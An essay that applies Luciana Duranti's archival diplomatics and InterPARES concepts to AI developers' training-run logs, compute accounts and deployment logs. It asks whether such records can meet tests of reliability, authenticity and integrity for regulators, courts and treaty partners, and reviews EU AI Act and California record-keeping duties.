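# Archival Diplomatics and AI Developers' Logs: Can Duranti's Tests of Reliability, Authenticity and Integrity Certify Training and Deployment Records?

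## What diplomatics is and what AI developers log

Diplomatics is the study of how documents are made, what form they take and how to prove them genuine. It began in the seventeenth century with the study of medieval charters. Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, adapted it to modern office records from 1989 and then, with colleagues, to electronic ones. The resulting model distinguishes reliability, authenticity and integrity, which people often conflate in everyday speech. A record is reliable if it can be trusted as a statement of fact. It is authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. Integrity, which together with identity makes up authenticity, means that the record is complete and unaltered in all essential respects.

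Companies that develop AI systems keep large quantities of logs that outsiders may want to see. A regulator may ask whether a company trained a model on the data it declared. A court may ask what a chatbot told a user on a particular night. Two states that had agreed to limit the size of training runs would each need to know how much computing the other's companies had used. In each case the developer hands over a file, and the recipient needs a reason to believe it even though the developer chose the program that wrote it, controls the storage that holds it and employs the people who have permission to edit it.

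### From charters to electronic records

Duranti's *Diplomatics* (1989) recounts that for most of antiquity, the law treated a document as authentic because a temple, treasury or public archive had preserved it, whatever the document itself looked like. People eventually began depositing forgeries in these archives, so Justinian's code and later papal decrees set out rules for recognising fakes. These rules covered only the outward form of documents from the chanceries (writing offices) of the day, and not the older documents that rulers and churches used to support their claims. Scholars later examined those, including Lorenzo Valla, who proved in the fifteenth century that the emperor Constantine's supposed donation to Pope Silvester was a forgery.

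Diplomatics became a discipline through a quarrel between religious scholars. In 1675 Daniel van Papenbroeck, of the Bollandist society in Antwerp, set out principles for judging old parchments and used them to declare a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery. He was wrong about the charter, and his verdict threw doubt on all the royal charters of the Merovingian dynasty, most of which lay in the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon replied six years later with *De Re Diplomatica*, which sorted about two hundred documents into broad classes and examined their material, ink, script, language, formulas, seals and chancery notes. In the nineteenth century Julius Ficker noticed charters whose date did not fit their place of issue, and proposed that the legal act and the writing of the document could happen at different times. A program or a person can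 likewise write a log entry well after the event it describes.

Duranti took from this tradition the warning that proving a record genuine does not prove its contents true. If the proper office issues a certificate in the proper form but gets a fact wrong, the certificate is legally and diplomatically authentic but historically false. A forgery can also be accurate. Medieval landowners whose charters had burned sometimes wrote replacements with the same content and counterfeit seals. A developer that lost a month of logs and rebuilt them from backups and memory under the original dates would also be forging records, even if their contents were accurate.

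Duranti's 1989 article was the first of six that ran until 1992 in *Archivaria*, a Canadian archival journal. The articles divide the field into general diplomatics, a body of concepts, and special diplomatics, the application of those concepts to particular documents. In a later set of lecture slides, *Diplomatics of Electronic Records*, Duranti describes the series as resting on the assumptions that diplomatics could renew itself without losing its foundations and that its concepts could guide the design of digital record systems. By Duranti's own account, the articles argued for the second assumption but did not test it.

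The test was a project at the University of British Columbia that ran from April 1994 to March 1997. Duranti and MacNeil, in *The Protection of the Integrity of Electronic Records*, describe the method as mainly deductive. The team began with general premises about what a record is and then asked whether they held for electronic systems. (The "integrity" in that title covers both reliability and authenticity; Duranti's later work uses the word in the narrower sense above.) A records task force at the US Department of Defense, which was looking for a theoretical basis for its own reforms, joined the work and supplied a modelling language for turning the concepts into diagrams that system designers could use.

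The researchers chose to model record-keeping from the viewpoint of the creator, the organisation to whose records a given record belongs. This matters for AI logs because rules that an organisation applies to itself protect it mainly against careless or dishonest staff. They offer much less protection when the organisation itself is under suspicion. Duranti and MacNeil did call for a neutral party, but chiefly to look after records that the creator no longer needed.

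DoD 5015.2, the standard that came out of the collaboration, has the same limit. The Department of Defense's *Design Criteria Standard for Electronic Records Management Software Applications* (1997) was binding on every part of the department. Compliant software had to block any change to a document once a user had filed it as a record, treat a revised version as a new record with its own identifier, and stamp each record with a filing date that nobody could edit. But "authorized individuals", chosen by the organisation, could still delete records and alter some of the descriptive data. The US National Archives endorsed the standard on November 18, 1998, according to an archived list of notices, *Department of Defense (DoD) Standard 5015.2*. The Department of Defense's *Information Technology Planning for Electronic Records Management* (2023) cancelled and replaced it. The military's Joint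 Interoperability Test Command, which used to certify products against the standard, has since closed its testing programme, according to a notice on its *Records Management* page.

InterPARES, the international programme that Duranti went on to direct, extended the theory. The InterPARES Project describes its first phase as a study of administrative and legal records in databases and document management systems. The second phase studied harder material, the records of interactive and constantly changing systems in the arts, science and government, and the third tested the findings in archives with little money. The Society of American Archivists' *International Research on Permanent Authentic Records in Electronic Systems* dates these phases to 1999–2001, 2002–2007 and 2007–2012, and lists two more, InterPARES Trust (2013–2019) and InterPARES Trust AI (2021–2026).

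The last of these has mostly studied the use of AI to manage records, rather than the logs that AI developers keep. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, gives its goal as using AI to keep trustworthy public records available and accessible. The programme of its October 2025 symposium, InterPARES Trust AI's *Artificial Intelligence to Benefit the Management of Public Records* (2025), lists talks on software tools, privacy, UNESCO's radio archives and digital twins (continuously updated virtual copies of physical systems such as buildings). The closest work is a study of "paradata", meaning information about the procedures, tools and people behind a record. Duranti's examples include training data, training parameters, performance metrics and logs, but the purpose is to let an archive account for the AI that it uses. The sections that follow go further and apply the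 whole diplomatic model to the logs that a developer keeps about its own AI models. This is an attempt at a special diplomatics for a new kind of creator, and neither Duranti nor InterPARES has made the argument given for it here.

### What happens in a training run

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model a batch of examples and measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, a quantity called the loss. The program then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. A training run repeats this process from a chosen starting point under chosen settings. For a large model, a run can last months and use thousands of chips.

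Chips fail during a training run, and engineers change their minds, so the program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. After a crash, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps that came after it. A log that nobody has tampered with can therefore contain two different entries for the same step, so inconsistent entries do not necessarily mean that someone altered the log.

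Two units express the size of a run. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that training consists of. Suppose that 10,000 chips run for 30 days. That makes 7.2 million chip-hours, and anyone who has the list of machines and dates can check the sum. The conversion to FLOP needs more:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

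Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the program achieved. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of 40%, the run comes to about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 38% it comes to about 9.8 × 10²⁴. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In this example, a difference of two percentage points in the developer's measurement of utilisation determines whether the presumption applies.

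### Three families of record

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogued the traces that AI development leaves, from feasibility studies to backups, for criminal investigators who do not know where to look. An outsider deciding what to believe can use three broader categories: records of how the developer made the model, how much computation it used, and what the model did in deployment.

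**Training-run logs** correspond to the first of these. They include the run's settings, lists of the training data, the code version, checkpoints, and measurements such as the validation loss, which is the loss on examples kept out of training. The training program writes most of this during the run, usually with the help of a framework such as PyTorch, and engineers may add notes by hand. Anyone with write access to the storage can change the files later unless the company prevents it. The likely outside readers are a regulator checking a declaration about training data and a court hearing a copyright claim.

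A developer that trains on rented machines may still control the log. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIBoMGen* that commercial training services such as Google Colab and AWS SageMaker have no built-in way of tracking a model's provenance, so everyone else has to trust the developer. They propose a platform that writes the record itself. The developer uploads data, a model and settings, but cannot run its own code on the machines. The platform trains the model, computes a digital fingerprint of every file and signs an inventory of the results. The prototype works but restricts developers considerably, since it accepts only classification and regression tasks in one framework, TensorFlow. No frontier developer trains under such restrictions, so the developer's own system still ordinarily writes the log.

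**Compute accounts** state how much computation the developer used, on which chips, when and for what. The raw entries come from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, and staff add them up. These accounts are easier to check than the other two families because a second party sometimes holds matching records. Staeves and colleagues list the contracts, payments and usage logs that renting hardware produces, and the developer can't alter the provider's copies. A developer that owns its data centre controls both the usage measurements and the totals, though the electricity supplier still has its bills.

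Even good invoices leave one column unsupported, the one that gives a job's purpose (training, testing or serving customers, for example). Somebody at the company typically chooses that label, and the cloud provider's bill for the same hours would look much the same whichever they chose. A regulator applying a compute threshold would depend on the label, as would a treaty partner trying to confirm that nobody had exceeded an agreed limit.

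**Deployment logs** record which version of a model served which user, what the user asked and what the model did. The software that runs the model for customers writes them automatically, often with one entry per call. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog, a detailed design for hospitals. Each MedLog record identifies the model and its version, notes any late edits to the model, keeps the input data and, where feasible, links to what the clinicians did next and how the patient fared. The record builds up from a stream of messages, so it can also cover a task in which the model consults databases and uses tools over many steps.

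Under Recital 71 of the EU AI Act, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, high-risk systems should allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, so that authorities can trace what a system did and verify that it complies with the law. Courts and injured users also have an interest in these log entries.

Staeves and colleagues note that people who think they are talking directly to a model such as ChatGPT or Claude are using a larger system, which screens their input and processes the output before they see it. The model's output can therefore differ from the text on the user's screen, and a deployment log entry that does not specify which of them it holds may mislead readers. The developer's administrators can alter or delete entries, and automatic deletion rules may remove them on schedule. A model working as an agent that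 can run commands may also be able to alter entries if it has permission to change the log files. A business that calls the model through its own software can keep a separate copy of every exchange, but a member of the public who used a chat window and saved nothing has only what the developer's website still displays.

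## When a log counts as a record

A chat history on a developer's website looks like a document but may not be stored as one. The website may assemble the page from several databases each time somebody opens it, and an update may change the page. Duranti and Thibodeau (2006), in *The Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Environments*, call such things "pseudo-documents". The tests of reliability, authenticity and integrity apply to records, so anyone applying them to a log must first determine which stored object, if any, is the record.

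Duranti and Thibodeau define data as the smallest meaningful pieces of information and a document as recorded information. A document becomes a record when a person or organisation makes or receives it in the course of a practical activity and sets it aside for action or reference. How the creator uses a document therefore matters more than how it looks. Anything the creator treats as a record while carrying out an action is a record, provided that the creator can keep it, connect it with other records and recall it later. A developer can set documents aside by rule. For example, an engineer who configures the storage to hold all serving logs for two years has set aside entries that the software has not yet written.

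### The six conditions

Duranti (2009), in *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics*, lists what a digital record must have:

1. An identifiable context, meaning the laws, organisation, procedures and technology that surround its making.
2. Five persons: an author, a writer, an originator, an addressee and a creator.
3. An action that the record takes part in or supports.
4. Explicit links to other records, through a classification code or another unique identifier. Archivists call this the archival bond.
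5. A fixed form.
6. Stable content.

Paper records often met these conditions implicitly. A letter's place in a folder showed which other letters belonged with it. Digital records need a code for this purpose, because a file's place on a disk doesn't show what it belongs with. Duranti and Thibodeau recount that InterPARES researchers examined 22 working systems in the project's first phase and found records in only 12, mainly because the objects in the others lacked a fixed form or stable content. Most of those 12 had nothing to show which records concerned the same matter. A record with parts missing is still a record, though a bad one, so these conditions are not especially strict.

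A digital record has a fixed form if the stored bits can reproduce the message with the presentation it had when someone first saved it. The bits may change, so a report converted from Word to PDF keeps its form. The requirement of stable content is stricter, because nobody may overwrite, alter, delete or add to the data. A log grows, so the file as a whole is not a record while the program is still writing to it. The developer can treat each entry as a record as soon as the program writes it, or close the file every hour and treat the closed file as one record. If somebody later removes a line, the hourly file is a damaged record, whereas separate entries are still intact records and the gap may be harder to notice.

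### What the system stores and what people see

A stored record consists of the digital components from which a computer reproduces the record. These include the content, the data that give it its form, and the rules for combining them. A manifested record is the reproduced record in a form suitable for a person or another system. One stored record can produce several manifested records, such as a pie chart and a table of the same figures. According to Duranti, the creator decides which of them is the official record by giving it a classification code or a retention period.

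Duranti and Thibodeau compare this arrangement to that of medieval notaries, who were too busy to write out every contract in full. A notary noted the type of transaction, the parties, the date and the property on the corner of a blank parchment and filed it. A separate book of formulas gave the standard wording for each type of transaction in a given period. If a party or an heir later wanted the whole contract, the notary or a successor combined the notes with the matching formula. People trusted the system so much that they rarely asked for the full version.

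Many deployment logs work in a similar way. The developer gives a model standing instructions that precede every conversation, stores them once, and has the software log only their version number beside each user's question. To see the full text that the model received, a reader must combine the two. If the developer edits the instructions and discards the old version, last year's log entries will produce a text that the model never received, even though nobody has changed the entries. The stored instructions, which correspond to the notary's formula book, therefore need as much protection as the entries.

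A digital object can vary and still be a record when fixed rules control what may change, so that the same query always produces the same result. Duranti and Thibodeau call this "bounded variability" and use it to sort digital objects. A reader can only open, close and move around in a static entity, such as an email or a snapshot of a web page. An interactive entity changes its content or form in response to input. If its rules are fixed and it draws on a fixed store of data, as an online sales catalogue does, it is non-dynamic and can be a record. A dynamic entity has changing rules, or depends on data that the system overwrites or takes from outside without storing. Duranti calls dynamic entities at most "potential records", which can become records only if their system is redesigned or they are moved to a different one.

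A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, even with the same weights, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, differences in how the chips group their calculations can change the output. A developer that has kept the question and the model, but not the answer, therefore cannot be sure of reproducing what the user read.

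### The five persons behind a log line

Suppose that at 02:11, with no employee watching, the software that serves a model to customers writes a log line containing a request number, an account number, the model version and a code showing that a filter blocked the answer. InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* require a record to have at least an author, a writer and an addressee, and Duranti's list adds an originator and a creator. One can fill these five roles as follows.

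| Person | Meaning | Candidate for the 02:11 line |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Has authority to issue the record, or commands its issue | The developer |
| Writer | Has authority to articulate its content | The engineers who designed the log entry |
| Originator | Holds the electronic address where the record arises | The developer, or the team that owns the service account |
| Addressee | The person for whom the record is intended | The operations team, an auditor or nobody |
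| Creator | The person among whose records it exists | The developer |

The precedent for this reading is the cash machine, which produces a record for the bank when it pays out money, without any employee taking part at the time. Duranti and Thibodeau insist that the author, writer and addressee are still persons, not computers, and regard the staff responsible for the bank's cash-machine policies as the "de facto writers". The law of evidence, by contrast, often treats a program's output as containing no human statement. Duranti and Thibodeau's solution suits the 02:11 line well enough, since an engineer chose its four fields and the meaning of each code.

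Duranti's definition of a writer fits an AI agent's own account of its work much less well than it fits the bank machine's slips. An agent may finish a task by logging that all tests passed and that it deleted some temporary files. The bank's staff could have listed every kind of slip their machine could print, but no engineer chose the agent's words or could have predicted them. The developer or the customer can still be the author, because the agent acts on their authority. But the writer must be a physical or juridical person, and the engineers who trained the model articulated the content only in a very loose sense. It would be more honest to label such text as the model's output and keep it separate from entries whose wording a person designed.

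The addressee requirement is a problem even for simple log lines. Duranti and Thibodeau require an addressee because an action must fall on somebody, yet software may scan a log for errors and delete it a month later without anyone having read it. A developer can formally satisfy the condition by naming its operations team as the addressee, but this gives an outsider little assurance. When one company writes to another, each holds a copy, and a forger has to tamper with both. In the table above, the developer and its staff can fill all five places. The condition would give outsiders more assurance if the addressee were a customer or regulator who received each entry as the software wrote it.

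### What kinds of record logs can be

Duranti also classifies records by their role in an action. A dispositive record, such as a contract or money order, puts an act into effect. A probative record, such as a receipt, is evidence of an act already completed. Both are legal records, meaning that the legal or administrative system requires them to exist in writing. Supporting records, such as maps and teaching notes, inform an activity, and narrative records, such as informal accounts of events, communicate information freely. Neither of these two kinds can prove an act on its own.

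If an agent sends a bank an order to pay a supplier, the order is dispositive. The entry that the serving software then makes in the deployment log is probative if a law requires it, and supporting if the developer keeps it by choice. The same line of text can therefore change from supporting to probative when a logging law takes effect. An engineer's diary of a training run is narrative, and under this scheme a court would want other evidence alongside it.

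Duranti added two further types of record to account for digital systems. Instructive records contain directions, such as a form with embedded guidance on how to complete it. Enabling records carry out actions in their stored form, as when a piece of software performs a transaction or an experiment, and usually have no manifested version. The settings file of a training run is partly both, since an engineer reads the same plain text that the training program loads. Duranti and Thibodeau describe instructive and enabling records as prospective, meaning that their main purpose is to guide or produce later action. A settings file that names a licensed dataset is evidence of what the developer meant the program to read, but to show what it did read, the developer needs a retrospective record, such as a list of the files the program opened during the run.

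### Five hard cases

A loss-curve dashboard plots a model's training loss and redraws the plot every few seconds. The plot lacks stable content because each new measurement changes it, and it often lacks a fixed form because viewers can rescale the axes and smooth the line. If a run crashes and repeats some steps, the program must also select which of two values to plot for each repeated step. Storing every measurement helps but is not enough to make the plot a record. Duranti and Thibodeau found a similar problem in an online atlas of Antarctica, where any two users who made the same selection would in principle see the same page. They still concluded that the pages were not records, because the atlas kept no date, addressee or information about the activity for which someone had opened the page. For a loss curve, the relevant activity is usually an engineer's decision to act on it, such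 as by returning the run to an earlier checkpoint. The dashboard should save a static copy at that moment, with the time, the display settings, the run's identifier, the engineer's name and the decision.

Checkpoints have stable content, as long as the training program does not overwrite old ones to save space. They also take part in an action whenever a run resumes from them. A file of weights can serve as an enabling record even though nobody can read it. However, it often lacks links to related records, so a file called "step_48000" could come from any of forty runs. To turn it into a record, the training program could write a companion file that identifies the run, the settings, the code version, the position reached in the training data and the previous checkpoint, and that contains a digital fingerprint of the weights. The developer would also need to keep the loading code because,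 as Duranti and Thibodeau point out, an active enabling record works only in the system where it arose or in one with identical functions.

The scheduler's usage table has one row per job, which the scheduler updates as the job waits, runs and finishes. Staff may later correct the label that gives the job's purpose. If each change erases the previous value, the table lacks the stable content that a record needs. VanMap, the City of Vancouver's digital map, had the same problem. City departments overwrote its data at every update, so the city could not reproduce what an official had seen before making an earlier decision. Duranti and Thibodeau proposed that the city save a history file before each update, along with a description of how each procedure used the map. An AI developer could similarly preserve the scheduler's data by closing each row when the job ends and entering any correction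 as a new row, with the reason and the name of the person who made it.

An earlier InterPARES proposal was to keep the latest state of a changing object with a complete log of its changes. Duranti and Thibodeau thought this highly impractical, but programmers now routinely do much the same with version-control software such as Git, so the objection mostly no longer applies to an AI developer. The developer must also save the definitions of the table's columns, since "hours" may mean hours reserved or hours used. A total obtained by querying the table becomes a compute account in the diplomatic sense, and therefore a record, only once a named officer issues it to a named recipient for some purpose and files it. InterPARES included the persons involved among its conditions for a record partly to exclude bare query results.

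An AI agent's stream of tool calls is the hardest case. A tool call is an instruction from the model to other software, for instance to search the web, run a program or send an email. The action is clear, but several other conditions can fail together. The content is unstable if the log gives only the address of a web page that the agent read, because the page may change. The links fail if several agents share a task and the log mixes their calls. The author is unclear because the user who set the task, the business that deployed the agent and the developer of the model all have some claim to authorship.

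Such a log is hard to repair afterwards. Cameron and Hamidzadeh (2024) argue in *Preserving paradata for accountability of semi-autonomous AI agents in dynamic environments* that systems acting under time pressure, including self-driving cars and tools for surgeons, produce records only if their designers build in recording from the start. They also warn that designers short of processing power and storage may treat record-keeping as secondary. For an agent, the recording software could open a file for each task, containing the request and the requester's name. It would number every call, note which earlier call led to it, store the complete reply and mark where a person approved a step or took over. It would close the file when the task ended.

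An evaluation report, which sets out how a model scored on a series of tests, is much closer to a traditional document. It has an author, readers and a fixed text, and it may support a decision to release the model. Its weak point is again its links. The model in the report may be a checkpoint from two weeks before the release, and the developer may have deleted the transcripts behind the scores. Rerunning the tests will produce new answers and perhaps slightly different scores. The report therefore needs to identify the exact checkpoint, the version of the test code and the stored transcripts, and the developer should file the release decision with it. If the report is a web page that staff keep editing, its content is not stable either, and each edition needs its own date and identifier.

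### Paradata

Most of these redesigns add paradata, which is information about procedures, tools and people. InterPARES has been studying paradata, and *Tracking the Functions of AI as Paradata & Pursuing Archival Accountability* (Davet, Hamidzadeh and colleagues, 2022) argues that the concept can help archives design AI systems and assess ready-made ones.

The term "paradata" comes from survey research. Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh (2023), in *Positioning paradata*, trace it to the sociologist Mick Couper, who saw in the late 1990s that researchers could use respondents' keystrokes and cursor movements to help judge a computerised questionnaire. Specialists in digital reconstructions of ancient buildings later used the term for the reasoning behind their choices. Metadata describe an object so that people can find, identify and manage it. In a training run, the run number and date are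 metadata, while an engineer's reason for lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, is paradata.

Not everyone accepts the distinction. Cameron and colleagues cite a panel on US federal statistics that called the boundary "meaningful, but nebulous", and a critic in the heritage field, Mark Mudge, who considered the new word needless jargon. The archivist metaarchivist divides the material differently in a personal blog post, *Algorithms, Archives, and the Layers We Usually Forget*, reserving "paradata" for design notes and justifications and putting logs and checkpoints under "processual data", the evidence of what the algorithm did. This division is useful for a developer's logs because an explanation of why engineers changed a setting can contradict the machine's trace of the change.

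The 2023 papers are mainly about archivists who process their collections with AI tools whose reasoning they cannot inspect. *Archivist in the machine* (Davet, Hamidzadeh and Franks, 2023) adds that paradata need not concern AI alone. *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives* (Feliciati and Duranti, 2025) gives more detailed lists, and describes a case study at the archives of the Bank of Canada that identified technical and organisational paradata. The technical paradata comprise the dataset and parameters used to train the model, the logs from the tool's use, and the vendor's documentation and version details. The organisational paradata include AI policies, project plans, staff training and impact assessments. For AI systems more generally, Feliciati and Duranti add the code, the model, the hardware and software design, maintenance records, and the data and results from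 testing and validation.

Much of this matches what a training run produces, including the settings, data lists, code version and validation results. But the logs in the Bank of Canada list come from using a finished tool, and the rest is largely what an organisation would want to know about a tool before relying on it. Neither list separately names intermediate checkpoints, the order in which the program read the data, crashes and restarts, changes of settings during the run, or abandoned attempts. The lists also omit chip-hours and the scheduler's entries, so they are almost no help in accounting for compute. An outsider would need all of these records to reconstruct a run.

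Feliciati and Duranti propose a second list, of operational paradata, that fits agents more closely. It is based on a loop in which sensors take in data, a controller decides, an actuator carries out the decision and the sensors register the result. The list includes logs of inputs, decisions, warnings and handovers of responsibility, and it separates actions under human control from those under the AI's control. With an agent, the text that a tool returns corresponds to the sensor data, the model's choice of the next call to the controller's decision, and the execution of that call to the actuator's action. A developer could use the list, with few changes, as a specification for the task file described above.

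Feliciati and Duranti also distinguish accountable AI from explainable AI. A person may understand how an algorithm works without knowing who chose it, who selected its training data and under what rules. This is why the InterPARES definition includes people. Automatic logs tend to be weakest on this point, since the only name in them may be that of a service account. Legislation has so far given limited help. Cameron, Franks and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating accountability*, read AI laws, regulations and frameworks from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Singapore. They found that the texts describe activities that imply a need for records, but that it can be difficult to identify which documents would be sufficient evidence.

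Even a complete set of paradata would not show whether anyone had altered a record. Feliciati and Duranti treat metadata as the evidence of a record's identity and integrity, while paradata document the context in which people produced and managed it. Paradata must also meet the six conditions to be relied on as records. An engineer's undated explanation on an editable wiki page, with no link to the run, does not meet them.

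## Reliability: form, procedure and legal duties to record

A log entry can meet all six conditions for a record even if the engineer who wrote it was guessing. Whether anyone should act on the entry depends on its reliability, meaning its trustworthiness as a statement of fact.

### Duranti's argument of 1995

Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity*, a conference paper that *Archivaria* printed in 1995, argues roughly as follows:

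1. People consult a record to establish facts that they did not witness.
2. A record serves this purpose if they can treat it as the fact itself. Such a record is reliable.
3. Only two things make a record reliable, namely a complete form and control over the procedure of creating it.
4. Seals, time stamps and secure storage protect a record after somebody has finished making it.
5. These measures can therefore help to show that a record is authentic, but they can't make it more reliable than it was when new.

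Duranti's example of a reliable record is a certificate of citizenship. An official who accepts one treats the holder as a citizen without investigating the holder's birth. Similarly, a regulator would be treating a compute account as the fact it records if it read there that a training run took 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and concluded, without visiting the data centre, that the run stayed below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

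A record's form is complete when it has every element that the legal and social system requires for it to have consequences. The most common elements are a date, which connects the person making the record with the information in it, and a signature, which makes that person responsible for the content. The procedure of creation is the set of rules for making the record, including who may sign what and how to route and file it. The rules may also require several people to record the same fact, or someone to report it to different addressees at the same time. A record is more reliable when these rules are stricter and the routine is more settled.

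Duranti compares two originals of a manager's memo with the same wording. The manager signs one and sends it through the records office, but emails the other directly to an employee without sending a copy to the office's files or requesting acknowledgement. A reader can safely act on the signed memo but ought to verify the email. Similarly, a developer's infrastructure and finance teams could each calculate the total compute and file their results separately, or an engineer could type a number into a message to the regulator.

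A copy can be more reliable than its original. In Roman towns, officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, and this public procedure gave the transcripts a standing that the parties' own documents lacked. A public register of training runs might give developers' compute accounts a similar standing, although officials would record what the developer declared without having counted the operations themselves.

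The fifth step was aimed at the habits of the early 1990s, when organisations were adopting electronic seals and digital time stamps but paying little attention to how their staff made records. Duranti thought the result was "the sloppiest records creation ever in the history of record making". Sealing an electronic message does not make it reliable if it has no prescribed form and no controlled procedure. For example, an engineer might guess a run's chip-hours and enter the guess in a spreadsheet, which a script then fingerprints and time-stamps. Anyone could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the file hasn't changed, but not that the guess was right.

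The third step is the easiest to dispute. An outsider might reasonably believe an engineer's casual email if the cloud provider's invoice and the electricity bill both matched it. Duranti could answer that this outsider has verified the fact, which is what a reader must do when a record is unreliable. The answer is fair, but it narrows the claim to one about when readers can stop checking. Knowing this is valuable to a busy official but much less useful to a treaty partner who always intended to keep checking.

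### The competent author

Duranti (2001), in *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records*, explicitly includes control over the author in control over a record's creation. The author must have the authority and capacity to issue the record and be responsible for recording its message. AI developers may find it hard to combine these in one person. A finance director may have the authority to sign an account of compute use without understanding utilisation well enough to defend the figure, while the engineer who understands it may have no authority to speak for the company.

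The 1995 paper adds that the person who generates a record should have "either the duty or the direct interest to make it accurate". A citizenship office gains nothing by certifying the wrong people, but a developer whose training run came close to a regulatory threshold has an interest in recording a low figure, even an inaccurate one. Reliability then depends on a duty to record accurately, which has to be imposed from outside the company and carry a penalty.

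Duranti's account of the Canadian army's logs shows how poor procedure can make a record unreliable even without proof of tampering. In 1996 a commission of inquiry into the deployment of Canadian forces to Somalia asked for the logs of the National Defence Operation Centre, an automated database of incoming messages from forces abroad. The commission found blank entries, missing serial numbers and duplicate serial numbers. Investigators found no evidence of tampering but could not rule it out. The centre had no standard procedures for the log, its security was completely ineffective, nobody audited the system, and staff tended to bypass it because it was awkward to use. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record of what had passed through the centre.

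Training-run logs can also contain innocent duplicates after a restart. The Canadians lacked a written procedure that would have explained the anomalies. If a developer's rules require an entry for every restart, naming the checkpoint and the first repeated step, an auditor can match each duplicate to a restart and investigate the rest. Without such rules, the auditor, like the commission, has no written procedure to help tell innocent anomalies from suspicious ones.

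### A reliable record with a wrong number in it

Accuracy, the correctness and precision of the data inside a record, is a separate matter. Suppose the run from the first section has a true utilisation of 40%, but the program's miscalibrated utilisation counter shows 38%. The software writes each entry on time in the prescribed format, and a competent officer signs the account the next day. The record meets all of Duranti's requirements, but it wrongly puts the run at 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold that the run crossed.

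Reliability therefore supports only a presumption that a record's content is true, and other evidence can defeat that presumption. Controlling how records are created improves their accuracy if the controls also cover the measuring instruments. For example, a rule might require an engineer to test the counter every month against a task of known size and file the result. A reader could then at least see when somebody last checked the counter.

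A second way of calculating the total can also expose the error. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's research service, presents two methods. The hardware-based method starts from the chips, as above. The parameter-based method starts from the model. For an ordinary language model, engineers commonly use this approximation:

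FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Each weight takes about two operations per token to produce the output and about four more to work out the adjustment. With 300 billion weights and 5.8 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% more than the faulty account. Repeated steps after a crash can't explain the gap, because they would push the hardware-based figure above this estimate. The counter or the token count is probably wrong.

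The cross-check relies on an approximate multiplier of six. The Joint Research Centre's collection notes that compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures and that standard methods are needed. In some models, for example, only a fraction of the weights process any given token. The developer also supplies both sets of numbers, so agreement between them is better evidence that the instruments worked than that the company was honest.

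### What the law requires developers to record

A record's form is complete when it has the elements the legal system requires, and the law prescribes very few for AI developers' records.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For these, *Article 12* requires automatic logging, *Article 19* and *Article 26* cover how long companies must keep the logs, and *Article 18* covers how long they must keep other documents. For general-purpose models, *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that a provider must draw up. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, and its *Model Documentation Form* is an optional template. In the United States, the main example is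 California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers developers of the most advanced models.

| Rule | What it covers | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 and Article 19 | Automatic logs of events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring | The provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | The same logs, where the deployer controls them | The deployer, who uses the system | Six months |
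| Article 18 | Technical documentation, quality-management documents, certifiers' decisions and the declaration of conformity | The provider | Ten years after the system reaches the market |
| Annex XI | Training process, data, compute, training time and energy | The provider of a general-purpose model | None stated in the annex |
| Code of practice | Annex XI's subjects in more detail, including superseded versions | Companies that sign the code | Ten years after the model reaches the market |
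| Senate Bill No. 53 | Unredacted versions of safety documents that the developer published with redactions | The developer | Five years |

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. The amendment has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. For general-purpose models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* dates the duties from August 2, 2025 and the Commission's power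 to enforce them from a year later.

Deployment logs come closest to having a prescribed form in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where Article 12 specifies the minimum contents. The log must give the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A diplomatist would recognise the dates, the matter and some of the persons, but the list includes no author and no link to other records. For all other high-risk systems, the article describes the purposes the logs should serve and leaves their contents to the provider. Technical standards may eventually specify those contents. In the meantime, the *Records guide* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, offers non-binding recommendations.

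The retention rule also has a gap. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs "under their control", so a hospital that uses a developer's hosted system may have no logs to keep. The developer can then lawfully delete the only copy after six months, if that period suits the system's purpose and no other law requires longer retention. These articles do not cover a general-purpose chatbot that is not high-risk.

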